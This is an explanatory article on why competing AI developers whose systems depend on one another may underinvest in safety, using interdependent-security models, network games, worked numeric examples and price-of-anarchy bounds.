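# Underinvestment in safety by competing AI developers whose systems depend on one another

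## What does it mean for AI developers to underinvest in safety?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) underinvest in safety when each, deciding for itself, puts less into preventing harm than would be best overall for everyone their decisions affect. Safety investment includes money, computing power, staff time and delay, since a developer that holds back a model for two more months of testing loses sales. Economists see the same problem in pollution, vaccination and computer security, where whoever takes a precaution gets only part of the benefit. It arises among AI developers because their systems run on one another's models, software and services, so a failure at one company can cause losses at another.

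Developers underinvest in safety when their investments in a Nash equilibrium fall below the social optimum. In a Nash equilibrium, each developer pursues its own interest, and none could gain by changing its investment while the others keep theirs. The social optimum is the set of investments that maximizes the total payoff to everyone counted. Most of the literature on shared security risks tests for underinvestment by comparing the two, as Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) observe in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*.

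Spending alone doesn't determine whether a developer underinvests in safety. A budget in the billions may be too small, and a tiny one may be enough if the developer's product can harm only the developer.

### Two developers, in numbers

Suppose developers A and B each choose how many units of safety work to do, where a unit is a fixed amount of testing. Each does the cheapest tests first, so the first unit costs $1 million, the second $3 million, the third $5 million and so on, for a total of $x² million for x units. Each unit saves the developer that does it $10 million in expected accident losses. It also saves the other developer $6 million, because the two systems work together and a failure in one damages the other.

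A will do the fifth unit, which costs $9 million and saves it $10 million, but not the sixth, which costs $11 million. B reasons the same way, so the Nash equilibrium is five units each. But a sixth unit would save the pair $16 million in total, more than it costs. The same is true of each unit up to the eighth, which costs $15 million, but not of the ninth, which costs $17 million. The social optimum for the two of them is therefore eight units each, and the investment gap is three units.

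| Units by A and by B | A's payoff ($m) | B's payoff ($m) | Sum ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| 8 and 5 | 46 | 73 | 119 |
| 8 and 8 | 64 | 64 | 128 |

Each developer's payoff is the accident losses it avoids minus its own safety costs. If A alone raises its safety investment from five units to eight, the pair gains $9 million, but A loses $9 million while B gains $18 million. A promise by both to invest eight units would not hold by itself, because either developer could return to five while the other stayed at eight and collect $73 million instead of $64 million.

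The $6 million is an externality, or spillover, which is an effect on others that the developer neither pays for nor is paid for. A stops where the marginal cost 2x equals 10, whereas the pair would want it to stop where 2x equals 10 + 6, so the spillover accounts for the entire gap. If every dollar figure were a hundred times larger, each developer would spend $2.5 billion on safety in equilibrium and still be three units short of what the pair would want.

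*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) notes that security investments with negative externalities lead instead to overinvestment. A developer whose defences merely divert attackers to a rival, for example, might spend more than the two would jointly choose.

### From airline baggage to AI

The theory began with airline baggage screening. In December 1988, a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bag had come from Malta through Frankfurt, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected it before it went onto the plane. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bags from airlines that don't. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked how this exposure affects an airline's willingness to pay for screening.

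In the two-airline example, an airline loses 1,000 if a bomb destroys its plane. The probability of this is 0.2 from the airline's own unscreened bags and 0.1 from unscreened bags transferred from the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because in one case in ten a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore does best by matching the other, so both screening and neither screening are Nash equilibria. The expected cost to each airline is 185 when both screen and 280 when neither does.

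This complicates the definition a little. Where several equilibria exist, developers may underinvest in one and not in another, so the problem lies partly in what they expect of each other. At a screening cost between 200 and 280, the example is again the harsher kind of problem in the table above. Neither airline screens, whatever it expects the other to do, though both would be better off if both did.

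Kunreuther and Heal also found that the incentive to invest in protection depends heavily on the kind of harm. A bomb damages one plane, but a virus can damage every computer on a network, and a fault in a widely used AI model looks more like the virus. With ten firms, none of the others protected, and the same probabilities and loss in both cases, their formulas imply that an airline would pay up to about 181 for protection, while the owner of a networked computer would pay only about 77. The computer owner's figure falls to zero as the number of unprotected computers grows without limit.

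*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good. In its "total effort" case, reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, like the strength of a city wall that many people build. The paper also analyses systems that are only as reliable as their least careful contributor. In the total effort case, agent i receives v_i if the system works and bears a cost of c_i per unit of effort. It therefore compares c_i with v_i times the gain in reliability, whereas the socially optimal comparison for two agents uses v₁ + v₂. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, everyone else free-rides, and total effort is always too low. The agent who does the work can also be the wrong one, because another could have done it at lower cost. As more identical agents are added, equilibrium effort stays the same while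 optimal effort rises.

Kunreuther and Heal's model makes two crude assumptions: an airline either invests in security or doesn't, and investing removes all the risk from its own bags. Naghizadeh and Liu drop both, allowing any level of investment and assuming that no level gives perfect protection. That is closer to AI development, where developers can do more or less testing and no amount of it rules out failure.

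Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied the comparison of equilibrium with optimum to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that the race to release first could push companies to underinvest in safety even if they would prefer risk levels nearer the social optimum, which makes responsible development a collective action problem. They conceded that the advantage of being first might turn out weak or absent. Unlike the airline models, their argument doesn't require the companies' systems to be connected, though AI systems are connected in several ways.

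### What connects AI developers

Shared base models are probably the clearest connection between competing developers' systems. A few general-purpose models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Even models that different companies trained separately may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Tsoy (2026) gives an example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, in which several competing travel agencies use the same model for their customer-service chatbots, and the model gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety training by the model's provider protects all the agencies, but extra training by one agency protects only that agency.

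Shared software and contractors create similar links between developers. If two developers install the same code library, or hire the same firm to label data and give its staff access to their systems, a compromise of the supplier exposes both, and a developer that audits the supplier also protects its rival for free. Kunreuther and Heal described a similar problem in office networks, where a hacker who enters through one unprotected machine can often reach machines whose owners paid for protection against outside attack.

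AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, add a more direct route for one company's failures to harm another, since one company's agent may place orders, edit files or run code on another's systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that errors tolerable in one agent could compound across a network of them. They list error propagation, correlated failures and cascading security failures among the risks. Their taxonomy establishes that such routes exist, but how much harm each one causes is an empirical question.

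One AI company's accident can affect others through customers and regulators, even if their systems don't interact. Askell and colleagues note that an unsafe product may bring burdensome regulation on a whole industry. Buyers also have little information about how safe a given AI system is, so an accident will probably make them trust careful developers less as well as careless ones. But it is less certain than in the other cases that an accident would harm other companies, because some customers may switch to a competitor. That competitor would profit from the accident, and would not have benefited from the safety work needed to prevent it.

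Safety work varies in how far it is a public good, which in the strict sense is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may under-provide AI safety because each company bears the full cost of its own measures but cannot capture all of the benefits. A published testing method fits the definition well. A safer model behind a paid interface fits it less well, since the owner can shut out those who don't pay and can charge for the added safety. Much safety work falls between these cases and benefits particular companies to different degrees.

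A dependence network, written G, is a table in which the entry g_ij, in row i and column j, gives how strongly developer i's system depends on developer j's. For example, three imaginary companies could form a network: a model maker, an app maker that builds on the model, and an agent operator whose agents use the app and sometimes the model directly.

| | depends on the model maker | depends on the app maker | depends on the agent operator |
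|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| App maker | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agent operator | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

An entry of 0.6 means that a unit of the model maker's safety work saves the app maker 60% as much as a unit of the app maker's own work. In the two-developer example, both links were 0.6 because a unit of the other developer's work saved a company $6 million, while a unit of its own saved $10 million. A company's row shows what it is exposed to, and its column shows who gains from its safety work. The model maker's column adds up to 0.9. If a unit of a company's own work again saves it $10 million, each unit of the model maker's work saves the other two companies $9 million in total. The model maker has no self-interested reason to count that benefit. For the agent operator, the neglected benefit is $3 million per unit.

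The entries cover only direct links. The agent operator also depends on the model maker through the app, and that chain has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as the direct link. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* calls the same object a "dependence graph" and examines how the number of links agents have affects their investments and the resulting externalities.

### Helping a neighbour and changing its incentives

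Connected developers can affect one another in two ways that are easily confused. Developer A's investment in safety may help developer B (a spillover), and it may also make B's own investment more worthwhile (complementarity). Brookings' *Interdependent Security Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas* includes both in its definition of interdependent security, in which other firms' behaviour partly determines a firm's risk and also changes the firm's incentive to reduce that risk.

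The two-developer example has spillovers but no complementarity, because A's units are worth $10 million each, and A does five, however much B does. Suppose instead that each unit B does raises the value of each of A's units by half a million dollars. If B does four units, A's are worth $12 million each and A does six. If B does eight, A's are worth $14 million each and A does seven. The half million is the strength of complementarity, δ, and investments that behave this way are strategic complements. If δ is negative half a million, they are strategic substitutes, and A does four units when B does four and three when B does eight, although B's work still helps A in both cases.

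Baggage screening is a complement, since one airline's decision to screen raises the value of the other's screening from 180 to 200. Vaccination is a substitute because a vaccinated person protects other people, who then have less reason to get vaccinated. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) makes the general point that every additional investor makes the whole network safer, but in some situations the incentive to invest falls as more people invest.

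One AI developer's safety work can plausibly either substitute for another's or make it more worthwhile. In Tsoy's model, a company that builds on a base model does less safety training of its own when the provider does more. Hardening a system against intruders seems to work the other way, because it achieves less if an insecure partner's agents can still get in. Safety work that helps other developers therefore does not necessarily encourage them to do more.

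### Whose welfare the optimum counts

The optima described so far maximise only the firms' combined payoffs. In the airline model, passengers matter only through the loss the airline suffers when a plane explodes. Kunreuther and Heal recognised this limitation and gave harm to outsiders as a separate reason for regulation. Their example was a collapsing building, whose social costs exceed the owners' losses.

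Unsafe AI can harm people who neither develop nor use it. Askell and colleagues compare AI failures to a brake defect that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars, and that led to the recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles in 2018. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that produce non-consensual intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts.

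In the two-developer example, suppose that each unit of safety work by either company also saves the public $4 million. The full value of a unit rises from $16 million to $20 million, and the optimum rises from eight units per company to ten. Each company's shortfall is then five units, but a model that includes only developers would put it at three. Even a perfectly enforced agreement between A and B would not fully close the gap, because each company earns $64 million at eight units and $60 million at ten, so they would agree on eight.

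Whether firms underinvest in safety can depend on whose interests are counted. Tsoy compares their investment with the levels that would maximise industry profit and "market welfare", which is industry profit plus the value consumers get from the products. In this analysis, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit and, if competition is strong enough, more than would maximise market welfare. But market welfare here does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers, so a firm can exceed both levels and still do too little for the people its product injures. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

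Counting the public does not always raise the optimal level of safety investment, though, because delay is a form of safety investment and people who would have benefited from a product lose something while they wait. The sum should include the public's net gain from one more unit of safety work, which is the harm avoided minus the benefits postponed. When that net gain is positive, the gap calculated for the developers alone understates the real one.

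## How far does the equilibrium fall short of the social optimum, and how is the loss bounded?

In the example of developers A and B, the pair's total payoff was $110 million at the equilibrium and $128 million at the social optimum, about 1.16 times as much. Economists call this ratio the price of anarchy. It is welfare at the social optimum divided by welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium, where welfare is the summed payoff of everyone counted. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The price of stability divides by welfare at the best equilibrium instead. The two ratios are equal for A and B because their game has only one equilibrium.

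Arithmetic is enough to calculate the loss when there are two developers with fixed benefits. When there are many developers and each one's safety work changes the value of the others' work, the calculation requires a model whose payoffs include the dependence network G.

### The standard game

The usual starting point is a game that Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, analysed for players of any kind. Applied to safety, a simple version gives developer i the payoff

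payoff_i = b x_i − x_i²/2 + δ Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

The first term is the value to developer i of its safety investment x_i when nobody else invests, at b per unit. The second is the cost of that investment, and the marginal cost is x_i, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The third is the value that i's investment gains from other developers' investments through the network. Each unit that developer j invests raises the value of each unit of i's investment by δg_ij, where δ is the strength of complementarity.

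Developer i takes the others' investments as given and invests until marginal cost equals marginal benefit:

x_i = b + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

Solving these equations together for all developers gives the equilibrium, x = b(I − δG)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. As a series, this is b(**1** + δG**1** + δ²G²**1** + …). The first term is what each developer would do if its neighbours did nothing, the second is its response to its neighbours doing that much, and the later terms are responses to responses, along longer and longer paths. Apart from the factor b, the sum for each developer is its Katz-Bonacich centrality, a measure from sociology that calculates a node's importance from all paths in the network, giving longer paths less weight. Ballester and colleagues' main result is that equilibrium actions are proportional to this centrality.

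The series has a finite sum only if the responses die away, which requires δρ < 1. Here ρ is the spectral radius of G, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and measures how strongly effects feed back through the network. Under this condition the equilibrium is unique, and developers who keep responding to one another's latest choices will converge to it from any starting point (Golub, 2025, *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*).

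The social optimum maximises the sum of all the payoffs. When G is symmetric, so that g_ij = g_ji, the product x_i x_j appears in that sum twice, once in i's payoff and once in j's. The condition for the optimum is therefore

x_i = b + 2δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

and its solution is x = b(I − 2δG)⁻¹**1**. The 2 is the whole difference between the two formulas. One δ stands for what i's extra unit gains from its neighbours' work, which i already takes into account. The other stands for what the neighbours gain from i's extra unit, which i ignores.

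This solution exists only if 2δρ < 1. Above that threshold the total payoff has no maximum, because a joint increase in investment always adds more benefit than cost. So when δρ is between ½ and 1, the equilibrium is finite but there is no finite optimum to compare it with.

### Five developers in a ring

Suppose five developers form a ring, each linked with strength 1 to the developer on either side, and let b = 1 and δ = 0.1. Each developer would do 1 unit of safety work if its neighbours did none. If both neighbours did 1 unit, it would do 1.2. As the developers keep responding to one another, investment rises to 1.24, then 1.248, and settles at 1.25, the solution of x = 1 + 0.2x. The social optimum solves x = 1 + 0.4x, which gives about 1.67 units each.

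| Per developer | Equilibrium | Optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.25 | 1.67 | 25% |
| Benefit of safety work | 1.56 | 2.22 | 30% |
| Cost of safety work | 0.78 | 1.39 | 44% |
| Payoff | 0.78 | 0.83 | 6% |

Investment is 25% below the optimum, but welfare is only about 6% below, because near the optimum the cost of extra safety work offsets nearly all of its benefit. Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum raises each developer's benefits by 0.66 and its costs by 0.61, for a net gain of 0.05. If all five developers raise their investment together from the equilibrium level of 1.25, the first small increase brings each a net gain of 0.25 per unit. That gain per unit shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the optimum, 1.67.

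When all developers invest equally, as here, the share of welfare lost is exactly the square of the share of investment missing. Investment 25% below the optimum loses 6.25% of welfare, and a welfare loss of 1% would mean investment 10% below the optimum. A price of anarchy of 1.01 is therefore not evidence that developers do nearly enough safety work.

The ring generalises easily. Let s be δ times the number of links each developer has, so that s = 0.2 in the ring. If every developer invests x, each gets bx − (½ − s)x². At the equilibrium, x = b/(1 − s), this comes to b²/2(1 − s)². At the optimum, x = b/(1 − 2s), it comes to b²/2(1 − 2s). Dividing the payoff at the optimum by the payoff at the equilibrium gives

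price of anarchy = (1 − s)²/(1 − 2s)

| s | Equilibrium investment (b = 1) | Optimal investment | Investment shortfall | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 11% | 1.0125 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 25% | 1.067 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2 | 33% | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5 | 67% | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 10 | 82% | 3.03 |

Stronger links make developers invest more, but also leave them further below the social optimum. If each of the five developers had links to all four others, s would be 0.4 and each would invest 1.67, which was the optimum in the ring, but the optimum would now be 5.

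As s approaches 0.5, the ratio grows without limit. Equilibrium investment stays below 2, while optimal investment goes to infinity. *Stochastic Graphon Games* (2019), which studies games among a continuum of players, has the same threshold for networks of uniform strength, but its ratio falls to 0 because it divides the equilibrium's social cost by the optimum's. Figures from papers that define the ratio differently may not be directly comparable.

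The explosion near 0.5, in the bottom rows of the table, probably reflects the choice of a quadratic formula more than anything about an industry. Under this formula, each unit of a neighbour's work adds the same amount to the value of a developer's own work, however much both have already done. Real safety work can't go on like that, because a developer cannot avert more losses than it was going to suffer. The formula is a more believable approximation at low values of s, where the optimum isn't far from the equilibrium.

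### A bound for every symmetric network

Most networks are not rings, and some developers gain more from safety work than others, so b may differ between them. Golub proves that the formula still gives an upper limit if s is replaced by δρ. For any symmetric network with 2δρ < 1, and any positive values of b_i, the price of anarchy is at most

(1 − δρ)²/(1 − 2δρ)

The proof uses the eigenvectors of G. Each is a pattern of investment across developers that multiplication by G rescales by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, without changing its shape. When G is symmetric, any set of standalone benefits b_i splits into such patterns, all at right angles to one another, and the patterns don't interact in the equilibrium, the optimum or the total payoff. Each pattern therefore behaves like a separate game, with δλ in place of s. If b_λ is the amount of a given pattern in the standalone benefits, that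 pattern contributes b_λ²/[2(1 − δλ)²] to welfare at equilibrium and b_λ²/[2(1 − 2δλ)] at the optimum.

The ratio for a single pattern is thus (1 − δλ)²/(1 − 2δλ), which equals 1 + (δλ)²/(1 − 2δλ). This is largest when λ is the largest eigenvalue, ρ. Negative eigenvalues give smaller ratios than positive ones of the same size because they make the denominator bigger. The price of anarchy for the whole game is an average of the patterns' ratios, weighted by their shares of equilibrium welfare, so it can't exceed the largest ratio.

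The price of anarchy reaches this bound when the b_i are proportional to the leading eigenvector, that is, when the developers with the most to gain from safety work are also the most central. Equal b_i meet this condition in any network where every developer has the same number of links, such as the ring, so the ring's price of anarchy equals its bound of 1.067.

A bound based on ρ can be much tighter than one based on a count of links, because one heavily connected company doesn't make the whole network as inefficient as its number of links would suggest. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) deals with sellers who set prices separately, but its formula for the equilibrium's share of the optimum is the reciprocal of the one above, with 2s written as μ. In one example, a central product interacts with four others that don't interact among themselves. A bound based on the busiest product's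 total interactions guarantees only about 82% of the optimum, while the formula using ρ gives about 97%.

The symmetry assumption fits AI worst. An app maker may depend heavily on a model maker that hardly depends on it at all. Suppose the dependence runs only one way, with strength 1, and δ = 0.5 and b = 1. Effects can't feed back, so ρ = 0 and the formula would give a ratio of 1, meaning no loss. But at equilibrium the model maker does 1 unit of safety work and the app maker does 1.5, while at the optimum both would do 2. Total welfare is 1.625 at equilibrium and 2 at the optimum, so the true ratio is 1.23. Averaging the two directions to make the network symmetric gives 1.125, which is still too low.

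Golub calls both this assumption and that of equal costs restrictive, and lists finding a bound without them as an open question. Unequal costs are a problem because rescaling a developer's payoff to make its costs match the others' also changes that payoff's weight in the sum. So for the networks that AI companies actually form, the spectral formula is at best a guide to what drives the loss, not a guaranteed bound on it.

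### A gap without complementarity

The standard game has another peculiarity. A developer that does no safety work gets nothing from its neighbours' work, since the term δg_ij x_i x_j is then zero. But a careless company still gains when its model provider fixes a fault. To allow for this, add a pure spillover to the payoff:

θ Σ_j g_ij x_j

The equilibrium can fall short of the optimum even without complementarity. Here θ is the value to developer i of a unit of a linked developer's work, regardless of what i does. Set δ = 0 and b = 1, and let θ times the number of links be 1. Each developer stops at 1 unit, where its marginal cost equals its own benefit. The social optimum is 2 units each, because each unit is worth 1 to the developer that does it and another 1 to its neighbours. Each developer's payoff is 1.5 at equilibrium and 2 at the optimum, a ratio of 4/3. The case of A and B was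 a milder example, with a spillover of $6 million against an own benefit of $10 million.

Complementarity and the spillover reinforce each other. In the five-developer ring with δ = 0.1, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the equilibrium at 1.25 but raises the optimum from 1.67 to 3.33. The price of anarchy is then 1.64, compared with 1.07 for complementarity alone and 4/3 for the spillover alone. Golub's bound does not include θ, so it can greatly understate the loss when safety work protects companies that do none themselves.

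The equilibrium does not change with θ, because θ multiplies only other developers' choices, which developer i cannot affect. When δ = 0, the equilibrium does not depend on the network. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) reports the same pattern in a different model, where an attack strikes a network at random. Equilibrium investments in that model do not depend on the network's structure, although the optimal ones do, and the equilibrium falls short of the optimum. An underinvestment theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) relies on a similar externality, taken from the airline-security model.

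### Bounds from security games

Work on computer security usually measures costs instead of payoffs. Naghizadeh and Liu add each user's security spending to its expected losses, and define the price of anarchy as the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total. One of their examples is Varian's total effort case with N users, where only the user with the lowest unit cost, c₁, invests, both at equilibrium and at the optimum. At equilibrium, this user stops investing when another unit would cut its own expected loss by c₁. The ratio is always above 1 because the optimum requires this user to keep investing until another unit would cut each user's loss by only c₁/N.

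Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011), in *How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?*, characterised the price of anarchy in two models of security investment and related it to the players' cost functions and their influence on one another. To see how influence limits the loss, suppose that developer i's expected loss depends on its own investment plus g_ij times the investment of each other developer j, with diminishing returns, and that each developer pays c per unit it invests. At equilibrium, another unit from developer j is worth at most c to j, since otherwise j would already have invested it. That unit is worth at most g_ij × c to any other developer i. The group therefore gains at most c times 1 plus the sum of column j in G, the matrix of the g_ij, and diminishing returns mean that further units are worth no more. Each dollar the group spends on safety at the optimum can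 therefore replace at most 1 plus the largest column sum in dollars of equilibrium cost, so the price of anarchy cannot exceed that number.

For the model maker, app maker and agent operator described earlier, the largest column sum is the model maker's 0.9, so under these assumptions their total cost at equilibrium is at most 1.9 times the minimum. For N developers whose work protects everyone equally, the bound is N. Unlike the spectral bound, this bound applies to asymmetric networks and is always finite for a finite group. However, it is loose, since with a bound of 1.9 the actual loss could be 80% or 2%.

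No such ceiling holds in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008), which models a very large random network of computers. An infection can spread from machine to machine and causes a loss ℓ, and each owner chooses whether to buy protection at a cost c. The paper compares strong protection, which makes a machine immune, with weak protection, which stops direct attacks from outside but not infection by a neighbour.

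In one example, an unprotected machine has a 1% chance of direct infection, each infected machine would infect one neighbour on average, and protection costs 2% of the loss from an infection. With strong protection, Lelarge and Bolot's formulas give a price of anarchy of about 1.1. Some owners buy protection and others free-ride on them. With weak protection, nobody buys it, because an owner would pay 2% of the loss to remove a risk of at most 1%. About 13.5% of machines end up infected, whereas there would be no infections if everyone paid. The price of anarchy is then 0.135/0.02, or nearly 7. In general it is h*ℓ/c, where h* is the share of machines infected when nobody has protection, ℓ is the loss from an infection and c is the cost of protection. Since c can be tiny compared with ℓ, this ratio has no fixed upper bound.

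These large ratios depend on the assumption that weak protection stops direct attacks perfectly. If one protected machine in ten thousand still suffers a direct infection, the same formulas show the ratio in the example falling from nearly 7 to about 4. If each infected machine would infect two others instead of one, the same small change lowers the ratio from 40 to 1. A single direct infection is then enough to start an epidemic even when every machine is protected, so investing in protection achieves almost nothing and the equilibrium in which nobody invests is no longer wasteful.

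*Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* found a similar result in games where several defenders face an attacker. In the simpler models, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of defenders. In a more general model, this happens only when several parameters are exactly zero. Otherwise, the price of anarchy approaches a constant as defenders are added. An unbounded price of anarchy may therefore be a sign that a model has left something out.

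Weak protection can also support several equilibria, including one in which everyone invests. *Coordination in Network Security Games* links very high prices of anarchy to this situation, in which everyone has an incentive to improve security but nobody wants to invest first.

Better safety technology doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. Lelarge and Bolot found that improving protection can lower the number of owners who buy it, because weak protection keeps owners reasonably safe only if many of them buy it, while better protection lets some stop paying and rely on the rest. Jiang and colleagues compared better technology with better incentives and concluded that technology alone may not make up for the price of anarchy.

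### Problems with the ratio

The price of anarchy changes when a constant is added to every payoff, even though nobody's choices change. If each developer in the ring also earns 10 from products whose sales don't depend on safety, payoffs become 10.78 at equilibrium and 10.83 at the optimum, and the ratio drops from 1.067 to 1.005. If each instead bears a fixed cost of 0.75, payoffs are 0.03 and 0.08, and the ratio is 2.7. In every case, investment is 25% below the optimum and each developer forgoes the same 0.05. For rich companies, a ratio based on total profits will therefore look reassuringly close to 1 almost regardless of how much safety work they neglect.

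Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) make this objection in general form in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. They work mainly with congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, that become slower as more players use them. If an amount that depends only on the other players' choices is added to a player's cost, that player's incentives don't change. But once such additions are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even when there are only two players with two options each and all costs are positive.

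Some of this sensitivity is appropriate. The pure spillover θΣ_j g_ij x_j also depends only on what others do, so it doesn't change the equilibrium, but it represents real harm averted, and a measure of loss should reflect it. A fixed cost that no choice can affect also changes the ratio, but it shouldn't. An outsider who sees only what developers choose can't distinguish a world with large spillovers from one with none, and so can't infer the price of anarchy from behaviour alone.

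Their other objections concern the worst case. When delays in a congestion game rise linearly with traffic, total delay at equilibrium is known to be at most 2.5 times the minimum. Piliouras and colleagues show that this bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because the equilibria that reach it are unstable and players who learn from experience would move away from them. But they also show that in large populations, players who react strongly to delays may never converge to an equilibrium, and their average performance over time can then be far worse than the bound on equilibria.

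This kind of instability is less of a concern in the safety game, at least in its simple form, because Golub's convergence result holds whenever δρ < 1. The game has only one equilibrium, so its worst case is the least favourable set of b_i, and real developers' values may be far from that set.

A guarantee that an outcome is near-optimal can also be weaker than it seems. Piliouras and colleagues show that outcomes that satisfy the standard definition may leave every player worse off than it could have ensured for itself, whatever the others did. This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium, because a player in that position would switch strategies. But the guarantees extend well beyond Nash equilibria, and in those other cases an outcome within a constant factor of the optimum may still be bad for everybody.

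For AI safety, a more serious problem is probably whose payoffs are counted. Suppose that in the ring, safety work averts as much loss for the public as it does for the developers. The developers still choose 1.25 units. With the public's share included, the total payoff per developer is 2.34 at that level and would be 3.06 at 1.67, the level that was optimal for the developers alone. Moving from 1.25 to 1.67 therefore raises the total payoff by 30%, compared with 6% or 7% when only the developers were counted. The optimum rises to 10 units and the price of anarchy to 4.3, though the 10 units again partly reflects the quadratic formula, in which benefits never run out. The results also depend on how much weight each party's payoff gets. Jiang and colleagues introduce a weighted price of anarchy, and *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative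 Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plain sum of payoffs from one that gives some agents priority.

An alternative is to compare expected harm alone, leaving out the cost of prevention. In the ring, the equilibrium averts 30% less harm than the optimum, and a regulator might care more about that figure than the 6%. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar measure. Its defenders have fixed security budgets and decide only where to spend them, so the costs it compares consist entirely of expected losses from successful attacks. The defenders can also misjudge probabilities, overrating small ones and underrating large ones, and the paper compares the resulting equilibrium with what a planner without those biases would do. Because the budgets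 are fixed, this approach can detect misallocated spending but not a total that is too small. Expected harm alone also can't determine how much prevention is enough, since more testing or a longer delay would nearly always avert a little more harm.

The investment gap avoids the trouble with constants and is measured in units a company could act on, but it requires an estimate of the optimum, which in these examples depended heavily on the quadratic formula. Golub gives a test that doesn't need the formula. It uses a matrix that records, for each pair of developers i and j, how many extra units of its own safety work i would be just willing to do in return for one extra unit from j. If the spectral radius of this matrix is above 1, some joint increase in safety work would leave every developer better off. If it is below 1, all of them would gain by cutting back.

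When each developer in the ring invests 1.4 units, another unit has a net cost of 0.12 to the developer that adds it and is worth 0.14 to each of its two neighbours. The spectral radius is therefore 0.28/0.12, or about 2.3, and all five should invest more. The spectral radius falls to exactly 1 at 1.67 units each and to 0.67 at 2 units. The test needs only marginal costs and benefits at the current level of investment, which are easier to estimate than a whole payoff function, though even those would be hard to obtain for AI developers.

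## What changes when safety investments are complements?

Safety investments are strategic complements when an increase in developer j's investment raises developer i's marginal return on its own investment, and strategic substitutes when it lowers that return. The cross-effect ∂²payoff_i/∂x_i∂x_j measures this change. In the standard game it equals δg_ij, so for linked developers it has the same sign as δ.

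Complementarity amplifies the effect of a change in incentives on investment. In the five-developer ring with δ = 0.1, each developer invests 1.25 times b, its private return per unit. Suppose cheap accident insurance lowers b from 1 to 0.9 for all five. Each would cut its investment by 0.1 if its neighbours kept theirs unchanged, but every cut makes the neighbours' safety work less valuable, so they cut further. Investment falls by 0.125, from 1.25 to 1.125. If δ were −0.1, developers would partly make up for one another's cuts, and investment would fall by only 0.083, from 0.833 to 0.75.

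If only one developer's return falls by 0.1, that developer cuts its investment by about 0.102, its two neighbours cut theirs by 0.010 each, and the remaining two by 0.001 each. The multiplier grows with the number of links. If all five developers were linked to one another, a cut of 0.1 in everyone's return would lower each one's investment by 0.167. Increases work the same way, so a subsidy that added 0.1 to everyone's return in the ring would raise each developer's investment by 0.125.

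### Benefiting from safety work and responding to it

The sign of the spillover doesn't determine the sign of the response, and all four combinations are possible.

| Effect of one developer's investment | The other responds by investing more | The other responds by investing less |
|---|---|---|
| The other gains | Screening bags before transferring them to another airline | Vaccination |
| The other loses | Defences that divert attackers to a rival | A safety record that wins customers from a rival, leaving it with fewer users to protect |

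At equilibrium, a developer's own net gain from a slightly larger safety investment is zero, so the total payoff changes only through the spillover, which is the effect on the other developers. If they benefit, the larger investment is better for the group, whether investments are complements or substitutes. That distinction determines whether the others then raise or lower their own investments.

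When safety investments are substitutes, developers usually free-ride on one another. Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton's 2007 paper *Public Goods in Networks* models this as a game in which each player benefits from the sum of its own and its neighbours' effort, with diminishing returns, and each unit of its own effort has a constant cost. Each player therefore wants a certain amount of effort in its neighbourhood and supplies only what its neighbours don't.

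Suppose five developers in a ring each want a total of one unit of safety work from themselves and their two neighbours. In one equilibrium, each does a third of a unit. In another, two developers who aren't neighbours do a full unit each and the other three do nothing. Neither is optimal, because each unit helps three developers but the developer doing it counts only its own benefit. If a developer's benefit from y units of its own and its neighbours' work is 2y − y²/2, and each unit costs 1, the optimum is 0.56 units each. Every developer then benefits from 1.67 units, compared with 1 in the first equilibrium.

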